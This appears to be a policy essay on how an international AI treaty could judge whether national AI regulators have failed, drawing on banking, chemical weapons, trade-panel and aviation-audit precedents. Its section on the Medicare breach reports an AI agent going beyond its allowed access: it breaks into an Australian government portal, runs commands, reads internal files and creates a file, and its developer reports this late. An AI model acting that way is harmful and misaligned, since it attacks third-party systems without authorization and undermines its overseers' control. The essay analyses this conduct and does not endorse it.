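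3. The chairperson investigates with the EBA's staff and convenes a panel. Its other six members come from the Board of Supervisors, where the heads of the national authorities sit, and must have no interest in the matter and no direct links to the accused supervisor.
4. If the panel concludes that there was a breach, it hears the supervisor's views on a draft recommendation and decides whether to put the draft to the Board.
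5. The Board votes, and a simple majority decides.
6. A supervisor that receives a recommendation has ten working days to report what it is doing about it. If it does not comply, the Commission can issue a formal opinion, and in some cases the EBA can then give orders directly to a bank.

The EBA and its sister authorities for insurance and securities markets rarely took formal action under Article 17, as Schammo (2018) noted. By February 2022 the EBA had opened two investigations, both about money laundering, according to the European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Banking Authority’s refusal to grant public access*. In the first, the Board found in July 2018 that Malta's Financial Intelligence Analysis Unit had broken EU law in its handling of Pilatus Bank.

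The second concerned Danske Bank, a Danish bank whose Estonian branch handled around €200 billion of suspicious transactions between 2007 and 2015. The Commission asked for an investigation in September 2018, and the EBA opened one on 18 February 2019. Its staff identified four breaches by the Danish and Estonian supervisors between 2007 and 2014, and the panel put forward a draft recommendation, which the Board rejected on 16 April. The EBA released the voting record only in October 2021, after the Ombudsman intervened. Thirteen supervisors voted against the draft, twelve abstained and only the French voted in favour, according to Vixio's *Estonia And Denmark Regulators Helped Vote Down EBA’s Proposal* (2021). The Danish and Estonian supervisors were among the thirteen and were, in the words of MLex's *Danske laundering probe saw Danish, Estonian supervisors vote on their own case* (2021),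 "in effect acting as judges in their own trial".

Without their two votes, the draft would still have lost by eleven votes to one. It is more telling that at most one of the six national supervisors on the panel can have voted for the draft the panel had proposed.

The Board had serious reasons for its decision. The minutes of the EBA's *Board of Supervisors meeting* (2019) record worries that the draft applied current standards to events many years old, that the duties in EU law were too vague to support a breach, and that the staff had relied too heavily on information from a non-EU country. Some panel members complained that the short timetable had limited their part in assessing the two supervisors' replies. Several people preferred a peer review or a report on lessons learned. The one member who supported the draft replied that the procedure was not a criminal trial and led only to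 recommendations for better supervision.

According to the minutes, a number of members acknowledged failings by both authorities but thought other authorities could face the same criticism whenever a bank they supervised was found to have broken the rules on a large scale. Every member of the Board supervises banks, so each had a reason not to set a precedent that might later apply to its own work. The European Ombudsman recounts that the European Court of Auditors also found written evidence that panel members were lobbied while they were deliberating.

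After the vote, the EBA declined to open investigations into two more money-laundering cases that the Commission had referred to it, because it thought the Danske decision left little prospect of success. The EBA's *Request to investigate a possible breach of Union law* (2019), a letter to the Commission, reported that the Board had rejected a draft, but the Danish supervisor, the Danish FSA (2019), announced that the Board had decided that the FSA "did not breach Union law". An AI treaty would need to state whether a failed vote clears the regulator or only ends the case, because a cleared regulator could resist a second inquiry when new evidence appears.

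Since January 2020, supervisors with a conflict of interest have had to stay out of both the debate and the vote, as has anyone who works for another authority in the accused supervisor's country. This fixes the most obvious problem but doesn't address supervisors' fear of setting a precedent. When the EU set up a separate anti-money-laundering authority, it gave much of the power over individual firms to an executive board of full-time independent members.

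A board of AI regulators would behave somewhat differently, because most of its members would have no frontier developer to license and so little reason to fear a similar finding against themselves. But they would have other reasons for caution. A small country's AI institute may depend on the American or Chinese regulator for early access to models, shared test methods or trained staff, and its head would hesitate to vote against a partner that could withdraw them.

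### A council of states

Diplomats answer to their governments, so a council of states openly weighs national interests, and its voting rule matters a lot. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has an unusual one. Any member state can demand a "challenge inspection" of a site in another member state that it suspects of breaking the treaty. The inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of all members of the Executive Council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) vote against it within 12 hours of receiving the request. They must consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope of the treaty, according to *Challenge Inspection Regime of the CWC*, published by the Indian defence institute IDSA. The Council may continue to discuss the matter, but this must not delay the inspectors.

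The Council has 41 members, so it takes 31 votes to stop an inspection. Neither the requesting state nor the inspected state may vote. Under the annex reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the inspectors then travel as quickly as possible. If the inspected state accepts the proposed site boundary, the two sides must finalize it within 24 hours of the inspectors' arrival.

Decisions of the UN Security Council need nine of fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members can block them. A permanent member must abstain from some decisions on the peaceful settlement of its own disputes, but it can veto enforcement measures against itself. If the same rule applied to AI licensing, the United States or China could block any finding about its own regulator. To stop an inquiry under the chemical weapons rule, either country would have to persuade about thirty other states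 to vote against it within half a day, and could not vote itself.

No state appears to have requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. In the early years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violations, which Iran denied, but never requested an inspection. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) discusses using the procedure in a civil war in which researchers had documented at least 336 chemical attacks. Governments may hold back because a request could reveal how they learned about the site, and because they could lose credibility if the inspectors find nothing. They may also expect a request in return. Defenders of the procedure would say that the threat of inspection deters violations even if nobody uses it. This is possible but hard to test, and the Syrian attacks suggest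 that any such deterrence has limits.

A rule that makes it easy for states to open an inquiry doesn't ensure that any state will. An AI treaty could also let the international body's own officials open one, as the European Banking Authority's chairperson can, so that no government would have to take responsibility for accusing another country's regulator.

The reversed vote also covers only the start of the process. The OPCW's Council considers the inspectors' report afterwards, and its decisions of substance need a two-thirds majority of all members, or 28 votes. Inspectors can therefore enter a country that has many allies, but the Council may still be unable to agree on what they found. Making a review easier to start than a finding is to reach has some merit for licensing, because examining a regulator's file does far less damage than declaring that the regulator has failed.

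The most detailed draft treaty on AI, published on the website If Anyone Builds It, takes a more conventional approach. The site accompanies a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The draft proposes an International Superintelligence Agency with a 15-member Executive Council, on which the five permanent members of the Security Council would have seats but no veto. Each member would have one vote, and a majority would have to approve a challenge inspection, so beginning one would take eight votes if all fifteen members voted. Under the chemical weapons rule, an inspection would go ahead unless twelve members of a council that size voted to stop it. The draft would therefore make it harder to begin an inspection than the convention does, although its sponsors fear a much worse outcome.

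### The body's own staff

Staff can work on a case full-time, and they don't have to return to a national ministry afterwards. The OPCW turned to its own staff after Russia vetoed the renewal of a joint UN-OPCW investigation in November 2017. That investigation had blamed the Syrian government for chemical attacks. In June 2018 the OPCW's member states voted by 82 to 24 to let its staff identify those responsible for attacks in Syria. The investigators' first report, in April 2020, concluded that the Syrian air force had carried out three attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. A year later the member states suspended Syria's voting rights. Syria and Russia rejected the investigators' authority throughout but could not prevent the findings from being published.

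In this case the staff established the facts and the member states decided on the consequences. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) divides the work in much the same way. Its inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to a 35-member Board of Governors, and the governors decide whether a state has broken its obligations. *Weapons of Mass Disruption* (Chesterman, 2021) proposed an AI agency modelled on the IAEA to enforce a small number of global prohibitions.

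Staff who make the final decision have an interest in the outcome. If the international body takes over licensing after a regulator fails, every finding of failure brings its employees more work, money and influence. Like the ICC prosecutor's office, they may also be reluctant to condemn a regulator they have trained. Their leaders depend on governments for their jobs. The If Anyone Builds It draft gives the Director-General a four-year term and allows a second only if two thirds of the Council's voting members agree, so six of fifteen members could deny a second term to an official whose findings they disliked. A single longer term would remove that pressure.

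Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026) proposes a treaty organisation that separates technical work into a Frontier Model Evaluation Facility. The facility would have its own protocol and voting rules suited to its task, because states with different interests often deadlock. Such a facility could establish what tests a regulator had run without asking diplomats to approve each step. But it would remain accountable to the organisation's governing council, which could discourage unwelcome inquiries if it controlled the facility's budget.

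### Independent panels

The United States has accepted outside review of its agencies in a narrow field for more than thirty years. The review covers the extra import duties that officials can impose when they conclude that foreign goods are unfairly cheap or subsidised. In the 1980s Canadian exporters thought the agencies were biased and American courts deferred to them too readily. The free trade agreement between the two countries, in force from 1989, therefore let a binational panel review these duties in place of the national court. NAFTA extended the system to Mexico in 1994. The United States wanted to abolish it when the three governments renegotiated NAFTA in 2017 and 2018, but Canada insisted on keeping it, and the successor agreement has preserved it since 2020.

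Each panel has five members, most of them lawyers. The two governments involved each choose two from a standing list of candidates, then try to agree on the fifth. If they cannot, they draw lots to decide which of them chooses. The panel reviews the agency's decision under the importing country's law, by the standard its courts would apply. It can uphold the decision or send it back to the agency with instructions, but it cannot set a duty itself. Its ruling binds the agency in that case.

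Several features made this tolerable to the US government. The panels enforce laws that Congress wrote, not an international standard. American exporters can challenge Canadian and Mexican duties in the same way. The panels also replace an existing stage of review, and the agency makes any new decision itself.

An AI treaty could copy most of this. If an American regulator licensed a model, a panel with members from the United States and the complaining state could ask whether the regulator had followed American law. The two governments would not need to agree on what a safe model is. However, a regulator that faithfully applied a weak law would pass. To prevent this, each state would first have to write the treaty's minimum assessments into its own legislation, and panels would then apply them as national law.

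The softwood lumber dispute, the most bitter of these, shows how far a binding ruling can take a dispute with a powerful state. In 2002 the US International Trade Commission found that Canadian timber threatened American producers with injury. A NAFTA panel sent the finding back more than once, and in 2004 instructed the Commission to reverse it. The Commission complied but complained that the panel had exceeded its authority. In August 2005 the United States lost its attempt to overturn the panel's decision, but it kept collecting the duties on the basis of a new determination. Canada recovered about $4 billion of the roughly $5 billion collected through a political settlement in 2006, later than the rulings entitled it to. Duties can be repaid after four years, but a model that an agency released in defiance of a panel would have been in use all that time.

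### States acting alone

If no institution can decide whether a national regulator has failed, states will decide for themselves. The international rules on armed force already have a version of the "unwilling or unable" test with no judge to apply it. Some governments claim that a state under attack from an armed group may strike the group in another country, without that country's consent, if the country is unwilling or unable to stop it. The United States relied on this argument in September 2014, when it told the United Nations that Syria could not or would not deal with the Islamic State's bases.

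In a 2012 article in the *Virginia Journal of International Law*, the legal scholar Ashley Deeks traced the "unwilling or unable" test to the old law of neutrality, which allowed a country at war to act against enemy forces sheltering in a neutral state that failed to remove them. She found that states invoked the test without saying what it required. She proposed that a state first seek the territorial state's consent or cooperation, ask it to deal with the threat and give it time to respond. The state would then reasonably assess the territorial state's control over the area, proposed measures and past conduct. It could skip the request if asking would warn the armed group.

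Critics dispute that the "unwilling or unable" test is law. The Belgian lawyer Olivier Corten argued in 2016 that too few states had accepted it to change the UN Charter's ban on force. In 2005 the International Court of Justice rejected Uganda's claim of self-defence for its operations in the Congo, partly because the rebel attacks were not attributable to the Congolese state, though it left open what a state may do about large-scale attacks by irregular forces. Supporters reply that a government cannot be expected to tolerate attacks on its citizens because a neighbour is too weak to stop them. This argument is powerful when attacks are under way, but it leaves the attacked state to judge its neighbour's efforts, and that state has a strong incentive to find them inadequate.

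Deeks's factors would make the attacking state think more carefully, but that state would still apply them itself. Countries hit by such strikes have seldom been able to strike back, so in practice the test describes what strong states may do to weak ones. A government worried about a foreign AI model could use the same test to justify sabotaging a data centre. It would probably have less evidence than a government facing armed attack, because the harm would not yet have happened and the other country would hold the file.

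Judging other states unilaterally is much less dangerous when the consequences apply only within the judge's own territory, as with the EU's list of banned airlines. A state could similarly ban sales of a foreign model in its own market without a treaty, but it could not stop the model's release in other countries.

### Burden of proof and standard of review

Whoever decides, the treaty must specify which side loses if the facts remain unclear. At the International Criminal Court, the burden of proof falls on the government that wants to keep the case, a rule the court applied to Kenya. The same rule makes sense for licences because the home state holds the regulator's file and controls access to the developer. An outside accuser could hardly prove that the regulator had skipped a test if the only record of the tests was in a file the accuser had never seen.

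If a bare allegation were enough to make the home state prove its case, however, a rival could tie up its regulator with complaints. Under the EBA's rules, a complainant must state a clear grievance against a named authority but need not show that the matter affects it directly. The chemical weapons treaty lets the Council consider whether a state that misused its right to request an inspection should pay for the inspection. An AI treaty could combine the two ideas. The complaining state would give specific reasons to think the regulator had skipped an assessment, and the home state would then have to produce the file. If it refused, the decider could presume that nobody had done the assessment.

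The burden of proof should depend on the kind of failure alleged. If the complaint is inaction, the home state should bear the burden because it can easily show that a review exists. An accusation that a ministry dictated the result is more serious and harder to disprove, so the accuser should have to support it with evidence about the order itself.

Who decides is a separate question from how closely they re-examine the regulator's work. An American court must accept a trade agency's findings of fact if "substantial evidence" supports them, meaning evidence that a reasonable person could find adequate, even if the judges would have reached another conclusion. Binational panels reviewing American duties must apply the same standard. Paragraph 5 of the illustrative clause sets a similar limit.

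Such a limit works only if reviewers apply it faithfully. In an earlier round of the lumber dispute, in 1994, the American judge Malcolm Wilkey complained in a dissent that a panel had disregarded the deference it owed to the agency. The same problem would arise more often with AI evaluations, where it is harder to say what a reasonable evaluator could accept. The Danske case also suggests that a regulator should be judged by the duties in force when it made its decision. Several members of the Board suspected the EBA's staff of applying later standards to old events. AI testing methods change so quickly that even a two-year-old approval could look negligent by the standards in use when it is reviewed.

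### When two states host most developers

Most of the important cases would be against the United States or China, and each would want to judge the other. If the international body excluded only the accused state from voting, as the EBA now does, a Chinese representative would vote on an American licence even though Chinese developers could benefit from holding the model back. The chemical weapons rule also excludes the accuser, but a government could keep its vote by asking an ally to bring the complaint.

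The treaty could bar both countries from voting whenever either of them was accused. States with no leading developer would then decide, and they would have a clear interest in careful licensing and no domestic company to protect. But both governments can influence those states by offering or withdrawing trade, weapons, chips and access to models. Neither government is likely to sign a treaty with this voting rule.

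A binational panel would be easier for the two governments to accept, since each would choose two of the five members. The fifth could come from a third country. If the other four split along national lines, the fifth would decide the case alone, so both governments would try very hard to get someone sympathetic. Votes did split by nationality in the lumber dispute between Canada and the United States. In 1993 three Canadian panellists outvoted two Americans, and when the United States challenged the result in 1994, two Canadian judges outvoted the American judge, Wilkey. Many other trade panels have been unanimous, so nationality does not always predict the vote, but it did in this dispute, where a great deal of money was at stake.

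The United States also alleged in that challenge that some of the Canadian panellists had not disclosed their law firms' work for Canadian governments and timber companies. Panels on AI would face this problem constantly, because people often move between jobs at developers and evaluators. A treaty could fill the panel mainly with judges and lawyers who have no ties to the industry, and have evaluators testify and disclose their past employers in public.

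Governments can also stop a tribunal from working by blocking appointments. Every member of the World Trade Organization must consent to the appointment of judges to its Appellate Body. The United States blocked new appointments, complaining that the judges had exceeded their powers, and by December 2019 too few were left to hear appeals. A treaty can guard against this with a list of panellists chosen years in advance and a default, such as drawing lots, if a government refuses to choose. A tribunal with all its judges in place may still come under pressure, as when the United States imposed sanctions on several judges of the International Criminal Court in 2025.

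### Who reviews the decider

The body that judges a national regulator may condemn a competent one or excuse a bad one. The home state will always contest the first mistake, because it has the motive and the lawyers to do so. NAFTA let governments contest panel decisions through an "extraordinary challenge" before a committee of three judges or former judges. A government had to show that a panellist had committed gross misconduct, been biased or had a serious conflict of interest, or that the panel had departed from a fundamental rule of procedure or manifestly exceeded its powers. It also had to show that this had affected the result and threatened the integrity of the system. The United States brought six such challenges under NAFTA and the agreement before it, and none succeeded.

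Narrow grounds for review prevent a powerful state from arguing every case twice. They also leave ordinary errors uncorrected, which is acceptable for an import duty but harder to defend when the decision could halt a company's most important product or let a dangerous one through. A review committee for AI licences might also need to allow challenges on the ground that the decider ignored evidence that would clearly have changed the result.

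Mistakes in the regulator's favour are easier to overlook. After the Danske vote, the EBA closed its investigation and told the Commission so in a two-page letter. The European Ombudsman took up the case only because an outsider complained about the secrecy of the votes. Almost three years after the meeting, she concluded that the two supervisors should not have voted, and closed her inquiry because the EBA had since changed its rules. Her inquiry did not cover whether they had broken the law.

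At the International Criminal Court, a state that has referred a situation can ask the judges to review the Prosecutor's refusal to investigate. An AI treaty could give any member state the same right when officials decline to open an inquiry or a panel finds no failure. It could also require the officials and the panel to publish their votes and reasons. Publication would expose panellists to pressure from their own governments, which was the EBA's argument for secrecy. The Ombudsman answered that colleagues on the Board could also apply pressure, and that secret votes made this more likely. The lobbying of the Danske panel supports her view.

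## What evidence would show that a regulator has failed

A panel or council that judges a national regulator needs facts about how the regulator works. In aviation, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, has collected such facts since 1999. Its auditors examine the government authorities that license pilots, aircraft and airlines, not the airlines themselves. According to ICAO, they had done audits or similar checks in 187 of its 193 member states by January 2025.

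### How aviation auditors score an authority

ICAO expects every state's oversight system to have eight "critical elements", which ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme* sets out in full. In short, they are:

1. an aviation law that gives inspectors powers and access to aircraft, premises and records;
2. detailed operating regulations;
3. a responsible authority with enough money and qualified people;
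4. minimum qualifications and training for technical staff;
5. technical guidance, tools and safety information for those staff;
6. procedures to ensure that applicants meet the requirements before they receive a licence or approval;
7. continuing inspection of licence holders;
8. a process for resolving safety problems promptly, with enforcement if necessary.

Elements 1 to 5 are things a state sets up, and elements 6 to 8 concern what it does with them. The auditors work through a list of standard questions (790 in the edition they used from 2022 to 2024) and mark each one satisfactory, unsatisfactory or not applicable. The state's score is the percentage of applicable questions marked satisfactory. If the auditors cannot obtain enough evidence that a state complies, they mark the answer unsatisfactory.

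The average score rose from 62.47 percent in 2014 to 68.67 percent in 2024. ICAO (2025), a paper for the organisation's Assembly, gives 67.71 percent for the end of 2024. States scored highest on legislation, at 78.3 percent, and lowest on resolving safety problems, at 57.1 percent. Over the ten years the first five elements improved by 9.6 points on average and the last three by only 3.7. Governments evidently find it easier to pass laws and train staff than to inspect and enforce. An audit that mostly counted laws and institutions would overrate AI regulators.

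Scores also go out of date. When ICAO compared successive audits of the same states, it found that 50 scores had risen, by about 21 points on average, and 39 had fallen, by about 15. South Africa's score rose from 91.23 percent in 2023 to a preliminary 95.12 percent in April 2026 after its authority corrected faults, according to the lawyers Nagiah, Geldenhuys and Laher. In ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026), the head of the audit programme, Serkan Simitcioglu, saw a need to consider time limits for old results. An AI regulator's score would go out of date much faster.

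Apart from the scores, ICAO can declare a "significant safety concern" when a state lets a licence holder keep operating below the minimum requirements and so creates an immediate risk to international aviation. According to ICAO's *USOAP Results*, the concern is about the state's oversight and does not necessarily mean that a particular airline is unsafe. This is the nearest thing in aviation to a finding of failure. Like the illustrative clause for AI, it concerns a permission that the authority should not have given or left in force.

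A state has about 90 days to respond before ICAO makes a concern public. According to Dawn's *Pakistan asked to resolve pilot licensing issue*, ICAO first posts an unresolved concern on a secure website for governments and moves it to its public site after 90 days. Thailand had 90 days to submit a plan of corrections after it reportedly met only 21 of 100 criteria in an audit. ICAO rejected the first draft and later declared a concern, according to ch-aviation's *ICAO officially institutes an SSC against Thailand*.

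Publicising safety concerns does not always get them resolved. ICAO identified eleven concerns between 2022 and 2024. At the end of 2024, nine concerns were open in Bhutan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ecuador, Liberia, Russia and Zimbabwe, including one that had been open since 2018. Russia's inclusion is encouraging for anyone designing an AI treaty because it shows that technical auditors can criticise a permanent member of the Security Council.

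Governments can also postpone audits. States postponed ten ICAO safety audits and related activities between 2022 and 2024, and asked to postpone about 30 percent of its separate security audits. In 2025 the safety programme had seven postponements and 20 completed activities. It opened 2,862 findings that year and closed 985. A home state with a controversial model awaiting release would have a reason to delay an audit, so an AI treaty should allow postponement only for specified reasons.

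### Whether the scores predict accidents

ICAO's report shows that fatal accidents have fallen since 1975. There are now far fewer than there would be if today's traffic had the lowest accident rate of 1975–1999. ICAO credits its audits with part of the improvement, along with better technology and other safety measures, but the trend alone cannot show how much each contributed.

A better test would compare countries with high and low oversight scores but similar traffic, aircraft and incomes. Poorer countries may have both weaker aviation authorities and older airports, so a simple correlation between scores and accidents would prove little. Fatal accidents are also rare enough that a small country with poor oversight might go many years without one.

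The scores are therefore good evidence of whether an authority does its job, but weaker evidence of how safe its airlines are. Evidence of how the authority does its job may be enough for a finding of failure, since the illustrative clause judges the regulator's conduct. But aviation standards draw on decades of accident investigations, which give some assurance that following them is useful. AI evaluators have no comparable record, so a regulator might get a perfect score just by running every test on a poorly chosen list.

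### What to measure in an AI regulator

An AI treaty could use the structure of the aviation audits but ask different questions. Six measurements would address most of what the clause covers, but each can mislead an inspector who takes it at face value.

| Measurement | What an inspector would ask for | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators employed | People able to run each required test, and the hours they spent on each application | A large staff may lack the right specialists, and a small one may borrow a good team |
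| Share of models tested before release | Completed assessments divided by all releases above the threshold, including use inside the company | A count of applications leaves out models that developers never submitted |
| Depth of access | The version tested, whether its safeguards were on, and how long the evaluators had it | A regulator may have full rights of access on paper and receive the model two days before release |
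| Conditions imposed | Limits on use, extra safeguards, and checks that the developer complied | A developer may accept conditions that it had already planned to meet |
| Independence from ministries and developers | Instructions received, staff's former employers, sources of money | Pressure by telephone leaves no document |
| Response to incidents | Days between learning of a danger and reassessing the licence | A regulator that hears about more incidents may look worse than one that hears about none |

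Combining these tests into one percentage would be a mistake, because plenty of staff and prompt incident reports could then make up for a regulator never having seen the model without its safeguards. ICAO partly avoids this problem by separately scoring the questions that matter most to operational safety. An AI treaty could go further and name a few omissions that would each justify an inquiry. Lack of access to the model should be one of them, because the other tests mean little without that access, but a shortage of staff should not.

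Inspectors would have to watch evaluations as well as read about them. ICAO recently trained more than 110 auditors to tell whether people use a safety procedure or it exists only in documents. It checks some corrections from its headquarters, but only where documents are enough, mainly for laws and written procedures. It sends people to check inspections and enforcement. US federal reviewers of state nuclear regulators also combine documents with observation.

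### A comparison of 24 countries

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) comes close to an audit of AI governance. The World Internet Conference, an organisation based in Beijing, published it in November. Zeng Yi, who works at two Beijing institutions, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the programme behind it. The study assesses 24 countries on 22 indicators. The researchers answered 130 yes-or-no questions about each country and used the answers to assign it a tier on each indicator, from S (the best) through A, B and C to D. Each tier has its own conditions, so a country cannot reach a high tier by collecting many minor points. The study gives no country an overall tier or rank.

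The results resemble ICAO's. Sixteen of the 24 countries reach tier S or A for setting and updating standards, and sixteen for monitoring risks. Only six reach those tiers for reporting incidents and near misses, and five for controlling deployment.

A country can reach S or A for deployment control only if an authority has suspended, withdrawn or restricted something since 2024. This separates powers that governments use from powers that exist only on paper, but a country whose developers had given no cause for intervention would miss the top tiers. The method also appears to count decisions by privacy and consumer authorities, so a government that blocked a chatbot for mishandling personal data could get credit for deployment control without having tested any model for dangerous capabilities.

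The study has bigger limits as evidence against a regulator. It measures a whole country's readiness, so published safety tests by companies and institutes can raise a country's tier even if its regulator never saw the models. None of the 130 questions covers how many evaluators the regulator employs, what share of models it tests or whether ministries can give it orders. The researchers used public information up to 31 August 2026, and they warn that a "no" means only that they found no evidence. Contributors included Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, which all have an interest in how governments regulate AI, so the results call for some caution, though outsiders can check them against the published criteria. A low tier would be a fair reason to ask a government questions, but it would not show that its regulator has failed.

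### Whether CAISI could keep pace

Critics can doubt a regulator's capacity before it has any record to judge, as Khan did with the US testing centre, CAISI. She argued that the mandatory tests OpenAI proposed would bind developers only if CAISI could keep up with every frontier release. She also objected that CAISI would develop its methods together with the companies it was measuring, and that there is no agreed way to measure loss of control or the speed at which AI improves itself. Yet she counted only about five frontier developers, few enough that direct government testing might be faster and more independent than building a new industry of private assessors.

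Her doubts concern a law that Congress has not passed, so they do not show that CAISI does its present work, voluntary testing, badly. If testing became mandatory, three dates for each model would help show whether she was right: when the developer gave access, when each required test ended and when the model went into use. Suppose developers released twelve models in a year and CAISI finished testing only seven before release. CAISI would clearly have fallen behind, but if the developers had handed over the other five a week before release, the fault might lie with them or with a law that allowed it.

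### The Medicare breach

On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. It was running internally, without the safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the incident from government documents. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It then found a way to run commands on the Medicare server without a password, and it read parts of internal files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

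OpenAI's security staff had recorded the breach by 12 August, during a review of earlier runs. They told the Australian government on 10 September, twelve weeks after the breach and at least 29 days after learning of it, by emailing an inbox for security tips from the public. Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, read the email the next day. On 15 September it confirmed the weakness and took the portal offline. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach on 19 September, and the public on 24 September.

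This is strong evidence about the company. OpenAI did not notice the intrusion when it happened, and it delayed reporting the breach after discovering it. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and that its response "was not good enough". He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without the email (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). OpenAI found the breach by searching its own records, and is now checking tests back to November 2025 (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, 2026). Punishing a company as harshly for a late report as for concealment would discourage such searches. Kwon said that OpenAI now monitors training runs in real time and had told New South Wales about a later breach within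 48 hours (KBC, *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*).

The breach proves much less about a regulator. Services Australia was the victim and had no role in approving the model. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that an investigation would examine why government systems had failed to detect the intruder, which is a question about the security of an old server. The documents do show that information moved slowly between agencies. Officials rated the breach as low impact and saw no regulatory implications, and a ministerial adviser did not ask until the ninth day whether anybody had told the AI Safety Institute. If Australia had an AI regulator responsible for incidents, those nine days would be mild evidence against the arrangements for notifying it. At present the gap is in the law, and the government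 plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

Under a licensing treaty, the relevant state would be the United States, where OpenAI is based. If the model was above the treaty's threshold, the United States would have counted as inactive under the illustrative clause even before the breach. The breach shows what inaction can allow, but it is not further evidence that the United States was inactive.

If an American regulator had approved the run, an inspector would ask whether the regulator had required the developer to monitor agents with internet access, when the regulator learned of the breach, and whether it then reassessed its approval. The regulator's delay would count from the day it learned of the breach, or would have learned under proper reporting rules, rather than from 18 June. The regulator might be blameless even for a serious breach if it had imposed sensible conditions and the developer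 had ignored them.

Early accounts of an incident may also be incomplete. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that when Australia announced the breach, ministers believed the agent's contacts with three other government sites were normal. By 6 October OpenAI had confirmed its agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state sites. A body that reached a finding in the first week would have relied on an account that understated the incident.

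### Why refusals and disasters are weak evidence

A regulator's record of never refusing an application, which critics often cite, is weak evidence of failure when the regulator has decided few applications. Suppose that one application in ten deserves refusal and that a sound regulator refuses exactly those. If the applications are independent, the chance that it refuses none of *n* applications is 0.9ⁿ. This is about 35 percent for ten applications and does not fall below 5 percent until there are 29. A regulator that decided four applications a year would need more than seven years to decide that many.

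How strongly a record without refusals suggests that a regulator has failed depends on how many applications deserved refusal, which nobody knows. If one in twenty did, a competent regulator would have less than a 5% chance of approving 59 in a row, and if one in five did, 14 in a row. These figures assume that applications are independent, but one company's models have much in common. Developers may also withdraw a weak application after a private warning, or add safeguards until the regulator is satisfied. A strict regulator might then never issue a formal refusal, so the conditions it imposes deserve more attention than its refusals.

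Ten approvals out of ten are still some evidence that a regulator approves everything. Such a regulator would always produce that record, while a sound one would produce it about a third of the time. Someone who initially put the chance that the regulator approves everything at 20 percent should raise it to about 42 percent. This could justify an inquiry, but hardly a formal finding against a government. Even the 5 percent standard would lead to false accusations against one sound regulator in twenty, on average.

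The absence of disasters is even weaker evidence about whether a regulator has failed. Suppose each wrongly approved model had a 1 percent chance of causing a visible catastrophe. A regulator that had approved 29 such models would still have about a 75 percent chance of a clean record. A disaster doesn't necessarily show failure either, because it may come from a danger that no available test could have found.

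Individual decisions are more informative. Inspectors could choose a few approvals at random and have a second team repeat the tests on the same version of the model, without seeing the first results. If the second team finds that a required test never took place, that reveals more about the regulator than a long series of approvals. A difference in results is harder to interpret because the two teams may have used different methods.

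### Getting access to the evidence

The regulator or the developer holds most of this evidence, and both may prefer not to share it. When governments are reluctant, ICAO uses mandatory information requests, which states agree to answer when they sign up to its audits. A late or incomplete reply can lead to a finding or a significant safety concern. ICAO sent these requests to four states between 2022 and 2024 and closed all of them satisfactorily. ICAO's experience supports presuming that an assessment never happened if the home state withholds the file.

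A regulator could also improve its file after the complaint, before handing it over. To prevent this, the treaty could require it to deposit a sealed copy of the file on the day of each decision. The developer's computer logs offer a second check, since they should record when evaluators used the model and for how long. In September, Services Australia similarly compared its own logs with OpenAI's account of what the agent had done.

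Developers will object that the file contains trade secrets. Under OpenAI's blueprint, companies would write their own safety reports and decide what to black out. The yearly audit would test a company against its own framework but would not check whether its report was complete. Khan suggests giving the regulator an unredacted copy and naming somebody to settle disputes over the rest. International inspectors could read that copy at the regulator's office but not take it away, and the treaty could exclude inspectors from countries with rival developers.

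Classified tests are a harder problem because a test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon may itself contain dangerous information. ICAO's *Limited Transparency and Significant Security Concerns* describes a compromise used in aviation security. Other governments can see two charts for each audited state on a restricted website, one of its oversight system and one of its compliance with security standards. An AI inspector could likewise report that a test took place and whether the model passed, without revealing the questions. But other governments would then have to trust the quality of the test, which is the point most in doubt. A small group of inspectors with security clearance could check the questions directly, if home states agreed. Khan finds that even within the US government, the clearances and data-sharing arrangements needed for this work do not exist in usable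 form. An international body would probably learn least about biological and cyber tests, where a bad licence could do the most harm.

Some failures do not appear in the regulator's files. If a minister orders an approval by telephone, an evaluator may be the only person willing to report it, and national secrecy law may make that a crime. The treaty would have to require states to exempt reports to the international body from secrecy law and to protect the people who make them. The protection must also be clear. Khan notes that the whistleblower provision in OpenAI's blueprint depends on the term "severe risk", which the blueprint does not define, so employees could not be sure that it covered them. Because a whistleblower may be mistaken or have a grudge, one account should be grounds for an inquiry, in which inspectors look for messages and records that support it.

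Some countries reveal far more than others. The nine-day delay in Australia is public because Senator Fatima Payman asked for the documents and the minister released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. In a country whose parliament could not ask, outsiders might have had only the government's press statement. An international body that counted known faults would therefore find most of them in the most open countries. To avoid this, it would have to demand the same records from every home state and count a missing record as a fault.

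## What the international body could do after a finding of failure

A finding of failure does not by itself stop a model. The illustrative clause ends with the finding, so a treaty would also have to specify what the international body may do next. The five possible responses range from lending the regulator a few evaluators to having other countries disregard the regulator's licences.

| Response | What happens to the disputed licence | What the international body needs |
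|---|---|---|
| Help the regulator | It stays in force while the regulator repeats its review with borrowed staff | Spare evaluators and an invitation |
| Instruct the regulator | The regulator must reopen it by a set date | A national law that lets the regulator reopen a licence |
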